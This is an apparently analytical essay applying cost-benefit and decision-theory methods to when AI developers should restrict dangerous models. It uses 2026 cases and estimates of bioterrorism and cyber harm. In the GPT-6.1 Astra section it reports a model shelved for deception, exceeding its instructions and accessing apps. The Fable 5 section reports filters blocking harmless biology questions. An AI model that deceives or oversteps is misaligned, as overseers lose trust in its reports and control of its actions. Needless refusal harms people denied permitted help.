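Suppose a model would help scientists develop a drug that saves 6,000 lives a year, and the drug has a 10% chance of reaching patients. If withholding the model for two months delays the drug by two months, the expected number of extra deaths is 6,000 × 2/12 × 0.1, or 100. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the delay costs $1.42 billion. An analyst who uses that value for the victims of an attack has to use it for these patients too. Counting only the drug's lost sales would value the patients' lives less than the victims' lives.

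If deaths make up nearly all of the cost on both sides, the value of a statistical life cancels out of the threshold. Righetti's headline estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year from AI-assisted bioterrorism comes to 2,000 over two months. If withholding the model would prevent all of them, the threshold is 100/2,000, or 5%.

The figure of 100 deaths is hypothetical, and a real one would be hard to estimate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times as fast. But clinical trials take years and most drug candidates fail, so patients don't get new drugs ten times as fast.

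### Why revenue is a poor measure

A company can overstate C by using its lost sales as the estimate, which is tempting because it knows its own revenue. Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month for a model and the company withdraws it. The company loses $200 million a month. If all of those customers switch to a rival model that has the same price but is worth $3 a month less to each of them, the rival gains that $200 million, and society loses only about $30 million a month.

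Revenue can also greatly understate the cost of a restriction. If another 50 million people used the free version, and each valued it at $5 a month more than the next best option, restricting it would cost them a total of $250 million a month, none of which would appear in the company's accounts.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists call the missing value consumer surplus, which is the most that people would pay for something minus what they pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of it from generative AI in 2024. US revenue from these tools was about $7 billion. Slides by Collis calculate the surplus as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months.

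In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) updated the estimate with two surveys of American users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for an amount picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

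| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. C requires the mean, for the same reason that B does, but the mean depends heavily on the about 12% of people who refused even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 contributes $60, or about half of the $124.50. That estimate could be too low, because some of them might have wanted thousands, or too high, because others might have turned down a hypothetical $500 that they would have taken in cash.

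For a decision about one model, the bigger problem is that the survey measured the loss of every AI tool at once. The average respondent used 2.6 tools. People who used several didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues see as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. If they are, losing one would matter very little to most users. The survey also leaves out the profits of companies that make or use AI, and everyone outside the United States.

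### A two-month delay

If a company holds back a new model for two months and people keep using the previous one, users lose only the extra benefit the new model would have given them during that time.

The surveys give a rough idea of how large that difference could be. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean value per user rose by $26.50, or about $3.30 for each month that passed. If better models caused the whole increase, a model that represents three months of progress is worth about $10 a month more to the average user than the one before it. If half of the 115 million American users would have switched to it, the delay costs them

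57.5 million × $10 × 2 = $1.15 billion

An analyst who used the full $124.50, as if these people had lost AI altogether, would get $14.3 billion, about 12 times as much.

The $10 may still be too high, because people may value AI more after learning to use it better, or because they use it at work. The Stanford researchers found that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although Anthropic released Fable 5 in that period. Users could also lose almost nothing by switching to a rival's model if it is as good as the one the company is holding back.

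But the $1.15 billion covers only American consumers, while most estimates of B cover harm to the whole world. Consumers in other countries and businesses everywhere would also lose something. If we guess that their losses would be about $1.85 billion, C for the two months would be about $3 billion.

### Three restrictions in 2026

Companies restricted several models in 2026. Nobody has shown that any of them was harmless, but the cases still help estimate C, because most ordinary users lose about the same amount from a restriction whether or not the model is dangerous.

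#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got a model of the same class on June 9, about two months later.

The defenders in the programme could still use the model, and theirs was probably its most valuable use. Everyone else had Anthropic's older models, and many might not have paid for Mythos Preview anyway, since it cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5 did later. Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it expected more demand than it could serve. If it was just as short of computing power in April, a general release of Mythos Preview would have reached fewer people than the size of Anthropic's customer base suggests.

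All of this suggests a fairly low cost, but nobody knows how many customers would have bought access or how many flaws defenders outside the programme would have fixed.

#### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came with filters that send some requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Those users still got an answer from a good model, so they lost only the difference in quality. Some of the requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, and society loses nothing when those are blocked.

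The restrictions affected some users much more than others, however. Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist got little benefit from the new model. In a small test by an unnamed author on the website seconds0, Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate of 36% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the tester deliberately included many questions on biology, chemistry and medicine.

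In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced that new filters had cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, where a restriction could lead to loss of life. Anthropic has not published an estimate of that loss.

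Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help with AI research, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company walked this back after a backlash. A hidden restriction harms users more than a visible one, because users who don't know about it won't know to switch to another model.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had no access to Fable 5 until July 1. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the filters. Anthropic says older models could find the same software flaws. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says it tested several other models, including two of OpenAI's.

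The suspension lasted 19 days. If every session is worth about the same, users lost as much value as they would have from 380 days of diverting 5% of sessions.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. OpenAI was judging the model's behaviour rather than designating its capabilities as dangerous, but the effect on users was the same.

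GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month, was still available. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, so the gap lasted between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. There is no public measure of how much better it was.

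GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. If GPT-6.1 would have offered part of that improvement, users went without that part for a few weeks. It is also unclear how much of the work on the shelved model OpenAI could reuse.

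OpenAI's revenue doesn't help much in estimating this cost. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. The shortfall is about $1 billion a month, but the missing model may not be the main cause. The people who disclosed the figures mostly blamed GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. And if some customers spent their money with Anthropic instead, OpenAI's loss is much larger than society's.

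### The same danger, different thresholds

A company that suspects a model is dangerous can choose between restrictions with very different costs. Suppose it needs two months to find out whether the model has dangerous cyber capabilities. Withholding the model for that long costs $3 billion, as in the example above. Filters that divert 5% of sessions to the previous model cost users 5% as much, or $150 million. If the filters also take $50 million of staff time and computing, C is $200 million.

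Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year, or $11.3 billion over two months. They assume that filters prevent 42% of this harm and that keeping the model inside the company prevents practically all of it.

| Choice for two months | Cost | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
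| Filters instead of no restriction | $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion | 4% |
| Withholding instead of no restriction | $3 billion | $11.3 billion | 27% |
| Withholding instead of filters | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion | 43% |

The company should therefore add filters once the probability of danger passes 4%, but withhold the model only above 43%. The 27% in the middle row is misleading if filters are available. At a probability of 30%, withholding the model costs less on average than releasing it without restrictions, but filters cost less than either. A company that compares withholding only with an unrestricted release would withhold too often.

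Filters are also easy to adjust. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology filters and narrowed them two months later, and it says waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". A company can therefore reduce the harm from a mistaken filter as it learns more, but it can't make up for the months users spend without access when it delays a release.

The 5% is a share of sessions rather than value, so the diverted sessions could be worth far more than 5% of the total if they include most of the model's use in drug development. If they made up half of the value, the filters would cost about $1.55 billion, and their threshold would be 33%.

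Giving the model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may be better than withholding it completely. Anterola and colleagues estimate, based on guesses about how well vetting works, that a dangerous model would then add only about $50 million of harm over two months. Even if the model is certain to be dangerous, vetted access is worth allowing when those customers gain more than $50 million, which is less than 2% of the $3 billion that everyone loses if nobody gets the model. Vetting reduces harm much less when the danger comes from the model itself, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model can exceed its instructions even when the customer is trustworthy.

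## How far the threshold moves when the inputs change

The estimates from the earlier sections can be combined into a single case, which is an illustration and not an assessment of any real model. It starts from the headline figure that Righetti gives for bioterrorism with AI help, 12,000 added deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, that is $105 billion a year. Suppose the company would notice and correct a false negative within half a year, and that safeguards prevent half of the harm. Then

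B = $105 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $26 billion

If restriction costs $1 billion, the cost ratio R is about 25 and the threshold p* is about 3.8%. The earlier calculation gave a B of $210 billion for the same deaths because it assumed a mistake lasting two and a half years and safeguards that stop 80% of the harm.

### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

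| Change | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | $26 billion | 3.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | $15 billion | 6.7% |
| VSL of $14 million | $42 billion | 2.4% |
| Tail cut, so average deaths fall to a quarter | $6.6 billion | 15% |
| Mean deaths, at four times the median | $105 billion | about 1% |
| 1,000 added deaths a year | $2.2 billion | 46% |
| 270,000 added deaths a year | $591 billion | 0.2% |
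| Two months until correction | $8.8 billion | 11% |
| Two and a half years until correction | $131 billion | 0.8% |
| Restriction costs $0.1 billion | $26 billion | 0.4% |
| Restriction costs $10 billion | $26 billion | 38% |

The threshold is C divided by the product of deaths, price per death, time and the share of harm prevented, so doubling any of these four halves it. The rows differ so much only because some inputs are far more uncertain than others. The two VSLs differ by a factor of 2.8, the restriction costs by a factor of 100 and the added deaths by a factor of 270.

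The price put on a life probably attracts the most moral discomfort, but disputes over the American value move the threshold much less than changes to the chance of an attack, the tail or the cost of restriction. Using the worldwide VSL of $1.3 million would have a larger effect, raising the threshold to 26%, which is a bigger change than cutting the tail.

The range from 1,000 to 270,000 is only rough, because it comes from subtracting the ends of Righetti's interval without AI (146 and 35,000 deaths a year) from the ends of the interval with AI (1,200 and 305,000). Subtracting the ends of two intervals doesn't generally give the correct interval for the difference. A proper interval would come from subtracting the death toll without AI from the toll with AI within each run of the simulation.

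The rule requires a mean, but the figure of 12,000 added deaths a year is a difference between medians. On Righetti's own inputs, the threshold near 1% in the row for mean deaths is therefore easier to defend than 3.8%. The medians from the experts who reviewed that model imply only 2,000 added deaths a year, which would raise the threshold to 23%.

Unlike the number of attacks, the cost of restriction is partly the company's choice, since filters are so much cheaper than withdrawal.

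### When the decision changes

A threshold can move a long way without changing what the company should do. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), part of the British government's guidance on appraising public projects, includes an imaginary project with a net benefit of £582,000. If equipment costs turn out 40% higher than forecast, the net benefit falls by about a quarter, to £432,000, but the project is still worth doing. The guidance then calculates a "switching value", the point at which a project stops being value for money. The initial investment would have to rise from £2 million to about £2.58 million before the net benefit disappeared.

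The break-even value of R for designation depends on p, the probability that the model is dangerous. Designation is right for any R above 2.3 if tests leave a 30% chance of danger, but only for R above 49 if they leave a 2% chance. A remaining probability of a few percent is realistic, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

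In the base case R is 25, so the company should designate the model at 30% but not at 2%. The next table gives the value of each input that would reverse that decision if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Base case | Break-even value if p is 30% | Break-even value if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added deaths per year | 12,000 | 1,500 | 23,000 |
| VSL | $8.75 million | $1.1 million | $16.7 million |
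| Time until correction | 6 months | 23 days | 11 months |
| Share of harm prevented | 50% | 6% | 95% |
| Cost of restriction | $1 billion | $7.9 billion | $0.5 billion |

At 30%, designation is still right across a wide range of inputs, including the experts' figure of 2,000 added deaths and the worldwide value of a statistical life (VSL). It would no longer be right if the restriction cost $10 billion or if the death toll were at the very bottom of the range.

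The decision at 2% is much easier to reverse. Using means instead of medians would reverse it, as would finding a restriction that costs half as much. So would a VSL of $16.7 million, which is within the range that the US Department of Health and Human Services considers plausible. Two analysts who both put p at 2% could therefore reasonably disagree about the decision, while at 30% their other inputs would have to differ much more.

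Anterola and colleagues found a similar result for cyberattacks. They conclude that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, and this conclusion holds across a tenfold range of baseline harm. Their conclusion about vetted access, however, depends on the inputs they chose.

### Changing several inputs at once

Break-even values for single inputs can make a decision look more robust than it is. With the experts' 2,000 added deaths the threshold is 23%, and with the worldwide VSL it is 26%. Neither change alters the decision to restrict a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous. With both changes, B is $0.65 billion, less than the cost of restriction, so the company shouldn't restrict even a model it knows is dangerous.

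One-at-a-time tests never include such combinations. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the problem. If a model has three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. Every point tested therefore lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With five inputs, as here, the equivalent share is 16%, and with ten it is 0.25%.

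In Righetti's model, if the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the expected toll stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the rate at which graduates attempt an attack rises, to one per million, the toll stays below 33,000. Making both changes takes it above 100,000, because the model multiplies the two numbers. Righetti's main scenario already assumes that they rise together.

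The standard remedy is to draw all the inputs at random from their ranges many times and see how the result varies. For a simple product, you can calculate the variation on paper. Suppose added deaths, VSL and restriction cost (C) are independent and log-normally distributed, with the ranges above as 90% intervals. Then uncertainty about added deaths accounts for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of the threshold, restriction cost for 40%, and the VSL for 2%. Even if the VSL ranged from $1.3 million to $14.2 million, its share would be only about 10%. The 40% share depends on the invented range for C, and would fall to about 13% for a company that knew C to within a factor of three either way.

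Treating the inputs as independent is a strong assumption. A cheap filter usually prevents less harm than a complete withdrawal, so a run that combines the lowest cost with perfect protection describes a restriction that isn't available. Analysts should sample linked inputs jointly or run a separate calculation for each kind of restriction.

The top of the 90% interval for the threshold is about 1,500 times its bottom. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suspicion that analysts avoid varying every input at once because the resulting ranges can be this wide. A range that reflects the full uncertainty can show how little the evidence supports, and analysts may be tempted to narrow the inputs until the answer looks respectable.

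### Average the costs, not the ratios

A company facing such a wide range still has to make one decision, but averaging the possible thresholds gives the wrong answer.

Suppose restriction costs $1 billion, and B is equally likely to be $2 billion or $100 billion. The average B is $51 billion, so the correct threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A company with a p of 10% should therefore restrict the model, which would avert $5.1 billion of harm on average. If the company instead calculated a threshold for each value of B, it would get 50% and 1%, and using their average of 25.5% would lead it to leave the model unrestricted.

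Averaging R works in this example because R is 1 or 99, and the average of 50 gives the same 2%. It fails when C is the uncertain number. If B is $20 billion and C is equally likely to be $0.1 billion or $10 billion, R is 199 or 1, and the average of 100 gives a threshold of 1%. But C averages $5.05 billion, so the correct threshold is about 25%, and a company that averaged R would restrict far too readily.

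The safe method is to average the costs and divide only at the end:

p* = average C / average B

where the average B is for a model that really is dangerous. Any link between B and C then drops out, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Links between the inputs inside B still matter, for the same reason as links between the stages of an attack.

Even a correct benefit-cost ratio doesn't show the scale of the costs and benefits. A $10 million filter that averts $200 million in harm has a ratio of 20, and a $1 billion restriction that averts $10 billion has a ratio of 10, but the restriction leaves society $8.8 billion better off than the filter does. British guidance now treats benefit-cost ratios as summary indicators, not decision rules, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

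### What it is worth to learn an input

A company can pay to improve uncertain numbers before it decides. Health economists have a method for working out how much to pay, which Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) set out for public health models in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. The value of information is the average gain from deciding after learning the answer instead of before, so information that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

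Take the base case with a p of 2%, and suppose the company sees three possibilities for the added deaths:

| Added deaths per year | Chance | B | Harm averted on average if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | $4.4 billion | $0.09 billion |
| 12,000 | 40% | $26 billion | $0.53 billion |
| 48,000 | 10% | $105 billion | $2.1 billion |

The figures in the last column average $0.46 billion when weighted by their chances. That is less than the $1 billion cost, so without more information the company should not restrict the model. If it could learn the true number of deaths first, it would restrict the model only in the last case, for a net gain of $1.1 billion ($2.1 billion − $1 billion). That case has a 10% chance, so the information is worth $110 million. Economists call this the expected value of partial perfect information, "partial" because it concerns only one input and "perfect"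 because it assumes the answer is certain.

The same calculation works for the other inputs. Suppose C is equally likely to be $0.2 billion or $1.8 billion, and the VSL is between $5 million and $14 million, with an average of $8.75 million.

| What the company learns | Value if p is 2% | Value if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is dangerous | $444 million | $700 million |
| The cost of restriction | $132 million | 0 |
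| The number of added deaths | $110 million | 0 |
| The right VSL | 0 | 0 |
| All four | $444 million | $700 million |

Learning the exact VSL is worth nothing in either column because no value in its range would change the decision. At 30%, the same is true of the restriction cost and the number of deaths, even though the number of deaths had the largest effect in the sensitivity table. The company should designate the model whatever it learns about either, and only better evidence about the model itself could help it avoid a needless restriction.

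The method also works for real tests, which never give perfect evidence about a model. For example, 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass the harder test from the first section. With an average B of about $23 billion, the threshold is 4.3%. At a p of 2%, a pass changes the decision, and the test is worth about $160 million. At a p of 30%, the test is worth nothing, because the company should designate the model even if it fails.

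The easier test, which 99% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones pass, has the opposite pattern. If the initial probability that a model is dangerous is 2%, the test is worthless, because a pass raises that probability only to 3.9%. If it is 30%, the test is worth about $280 million, because a fail lowers the probability enough to clear the model. A company that runs the same tests on every model, regardless of the initial probability, will waste some money.

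*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) disputes that a single number can rank evaluations in this way. It argues that informational value has several dimensions, that results depend on details of the test's design, and that someone must judge which remaining differences matter for a particular model and risk. If two evaluations are about equally informative, it would require only the less burdensome one. The objection to a single number is fair where a test serves several purposes, such as revealing a new kind of attack as well as informing one designation. But for a single decision with an agreed B and C, dollars are a reasonable common measure, and using them can show that a popular test has no value for that decision.

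### Which inputs deserve the research money

According to Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024) in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, whether an input is worth studying depends on how uncertain it is, how strongly it affects the result, and how close the decision is. Usually a few inputs matter much more than the rest. In their model comparing two cancer treatments, resolving 2 of the 21 uncertain inputs captured 71.5% of the value of resolving all of them.

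They also warn that the values of separate inputs can't simply be added together. In the table above, the four values in the 2% column total $686 million, yet learning everything is worth only $444 million, because once the company knows whether the model is dangerous, the other facts can't change its decision. The cancer model shows the reverse. Learning one of the two main inputs was worth 0.36 healthy years of life annually and learning the other was worth 0.19, but learning both was worth 2.41, so an analyst who valued each study separately might have funded neither. The favoured treatment already had a 99.5% chance of being the better choice, and it usually took unfavourable findings on both inputs to change that choice.

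When there are too many inputs for a table, analysts use simulations. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*, a study of programmes for young offenders, ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, it compared the programme that performed best with the programme that was best on average across all of them. The average difference, which is the value of perfect information, was €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 eligible adolescents.

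An uplift trial like the one by Hong and colleagues lasts eight weeks, and the previous section put the cost of withholding a model for two months at about $3 billion. Even a perfect answer would be worth only $700 million, so a company shouldn't hold back a model just to wait for a trial. But if the model is available with filters during the trial, or if several developers can use the result for their own decisions, the same trial could easily be worthwhile.

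Some valuable facts are also hard to learn. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether known viruses would spread. More research may not help much with the number of attempts, although governments have private information that could. Public records show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, while some experts Righetti consulted believe more than 10 people a year intend to use it. Nobody knows whether records of would-be virus attacks are as incomplete. If the true rate of attempts were twice Righetti's estimate, B in the base case would double to $52.5 billion, and a 2% chance that the model is dangerous would be enough to justify restricting it.

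## Ways to decide when the numbers are disputed

Even if experts never agree on how often someone would attempt an attack with an engineered virus, they can agree on how likely an attack would have to be for a restriction to be worth its cost. Break-even analysis calculates that likelihood from the restriction's cost. The previous section did this for one input at a time, with a fixed value of p, the probability that the model is dangerous. An analyst can also leave both p and the chance of an attack unspecified.

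In the base case, restriction costs $1 billion (C) and averts $26 billion of harm (B) if the model is dangerous. Restriction averts a quarter of one year's added harm, so it breaks even when the model's expected added harm is $4 billion a year. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the average in Righetti's model, costs about $22 trillion at $8.75 million per death. Restriction therefore pays for itself if releasing the model adds at least 0.018 percentage points (about 1 in 5,500) to the yearly chance of such an epidemic. That figure is the chance that the model is dangerous (p) multiplied by the yearly chance of an epidemic it would add if it is. If a company puts p at 30%, a dangerous model would have to add 0.06 points.

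### Break-even analysis in US regulation

American agencies use this method when they can't put a dollar value on an important benefit. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on regulatory analysis, an agency should work out how small the unpriced benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. That version is in force. OMB replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) dates the 2023 version's withdrawal to January, probably because President Trump ordered it on January 31.

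Break-even analysis suits terrorism rules because nobody knows how many attacks a rule prevents. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security proposed security standards for driving licences under the REAL ID Act, at a cost of about $23 billion over ten years. The department calculated that the rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of an attack like September 11 by 3.6 percentage points, counting only $64 billion of immediate damage. If long-run losses were included, bringing the total to $375 billion, a cut of 0.61 points would be enough.

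Those numbers help only someone who can judge whether better driving licences would reduce the risk by that much. If the yearly chance of another September 11 was already below 0.61%, no rule could reduce it by 0.61 percentage points. Break-even analysis replaces the question of how likely an event is with the easier question of whether it is likelier than a given figure, but people still have to answer that question.

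Sometimes the answer is obvious even when the numbers are disputed. In 2011, John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart found that to justify the extra $75 billion a year it was spending on homeland security, the United States would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each as bad as the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would have been if it had worked. That is more than four attacks a day, and nobody believes that many were coming.

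In the biological example, however, the break-even value of 0.06 percentage points lies between the lowest quarter of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected (0.005% or less) and the highest quarter (1% or more), so forecasters at both ends could see the same calculation as confirming their view.

Insurers could at least supply better estimates of the loss. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can price a specified disaster without estimating how likely it is. An analyst could then divide the cost of a restriction by the estimated loss to get a break-even probability.

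### Break-even studies of AI risk

RAND has applied this reasoning to AI twice. The first study was Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). According to RAND's summary, it examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger built scenarios with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters.

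Most of these incidents are not catastrophes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes even the largest as well below that level, but warns that frequent incidents could add up to a very large total. For comparison, a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion. A preparedness programme that costs $130 million a year and halves the damage from an AI incident of that size would break even if such incidents happened once every 50 years. People have some intuition for events that happen this often, so their frequency is much easier to judge than that of an engineered epidemic.

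RAND's second study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, came out in March 2026. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it uses break-even analysis to examine whether a large national research programme could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Funding research is less certain to reduce risk than restricting one model, because the research may produce no useful safeguard. The break-even calculation therefore has to account for both the chance of a disaster and the chance that the research works.

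In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones estimates how much spending to reduce existential risk from AI is justified. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones said in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026) that a 1% risk is enough to make economically large actions worthwhile.

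Jones leaves open how effective the spending would be, but its break-even effectiveness can also be calculated. One percent of US GDP is about $900 per person a year, or $18,000 over 20 years before discounting. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about 18% of that risk to pay for itself. No one knows whether any research programme could do that.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates a break-even probability for extinction, the largest possible loss. If the risk arises only once, at the moment AI takes over, transformative AI is worth having only when the probability of extinction is below 0.28%. But published estimates of that probability range from close to zero to well above 10%.

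### Minimax regret

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Minimax regret starts from how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. The base case has four possible regrets:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Do not restrict | $25 billion | 0 | $25 billion |

A false positive costs $1 billion and a false negative costs $25 billion. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller worst regret, so the company restricts.

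The worst regret is C if the company restricts the model and B − C if it doesn't, so the rule favors restriction whenever B is more than 2C. The rule doesn't require an estimate of p, but it leads to the same choices as minimizing average cost with p set at 50%, which is very high for most models. If p is 1%, restriction averts an average of $0.26 billion in harm at a cost of $1 billion. A company that followed the rule for every such model would lose an average of $0.74 billion on each.

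The company would also have no reason to test its models, because no result short of certainty could change the decision. Giving the rule a range for p fixes this. The worst regret from restricting then occurs at the bottom of the range, and the worst regret from not restricting occurs at the top. The two are equal when the midpoint of the range equals the usual threshold, C/B. With a range of 1% to 6%, for example, the midpoint is 3.5%, slightly below the threshold of 3.8%, so the company shouldn't restrict the model.

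Another problem is that regret depends on what else the company could have done. Suppose restriction costs $2 billion and averts $5 billion in harm if the model is dangerous. The worst regret is $2 billion from restricting and $3 billion from a normal release, so the company restricts. Now suppose it could also publish the model's weights, which would bring $2 billion in extra benefits if the model is harmless and $5 billion in extra harm if it is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model would then mean missing those benefits as well, so its worst regret rises to $4 billion. The worst regret from a normal release is still $3 billion, and the worst regret from publishing the weights is $8 billion. The company would never choose to publish, but having that option makes it switch from restricting to a normal release.

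#### Restricting part of the access

The economist Charles Manski has proposed a mixed version of minimax regret for choices such as which medical treatment to give a population. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), Manski shows that giving some people one treatment and the rest another can have a smaller worst regret than giving everyone the same one. If a company restricts a share s of the access to its model, the regret is s × C if the model is harmless and (1 − s) × (B − C) if it is dangerous. The two are equal when

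s = 1 − C/B

which is 96% in the base case. The worst regret falls from $1 billion to $0.96 billion, so the mixture hardly matters here. It matters much more when the errors are of similar size. If B is $2 billion, the company restricts half of the access and cuts its worst regret by half.

In medicine, diversifying also lets doctors learn which treatment works. A company that gave 4% of users full access would likewise learn something about misuse, but it would learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe from a few months without one. The formula also assumes that 4% of the access brings 4% of the harm. If attackers share or steal accounts, much more than 4% of them could get access, and one is enough to start an epidemic.

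### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin is more cautious. The company picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. If the worst result is that the model is dangerous, the base-case loss is about $27 billion with restriction and $53 billion without it, so the company restricts. It would restrict whenever B is larger than C, even if the difference were a dollar and p were one in a million.

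This depends on how the analyst describes the worst case. Both figures are averages over years with and without an epidemic. If the worst case is an actual epidemic, and safeguards make one less likely but still possible, then the worst result of either choice is the same $22 trillion disaster. Restriction costs an extra $1 billion, so a strict reading of maximin favours leaving the model unrestricted.

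The precautionary principle is a looser version of the same idea. Under a mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new, so a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

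The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every choice carries risks. Restricting a model might leave hospitals exposed to flaws that it would have found, or delay a vaccine for the next natural pandemic. The principle would therefore forbid both restricting the model and releasing it, unless the people applying it looked only at the dangers of the new technology. Maximin can also favour release. If the worst result of restricting the model would cost $100 billion and the worst result of releasing it $53 billion, maximin would favour release, however unlikely the $100 billion loss was.

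Sunstein accepts some precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, points out that for catastrophic dangers he asks regulators only to choose the cheapest means of achieving their ends. This is a test of cost-effectiveness and, unlike cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't require the benefits of the goal to exceed its costs. The paper uses this distinction against critics such as John McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against current regulation of existential risk from AI because AI's benefits are certain and the danger is disputed.

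The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers another defence in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would use maximin only when there are no reliable probabilities, when people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to unacceptable results. The threats must also be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster under one option doesn't offset a credible one under another.

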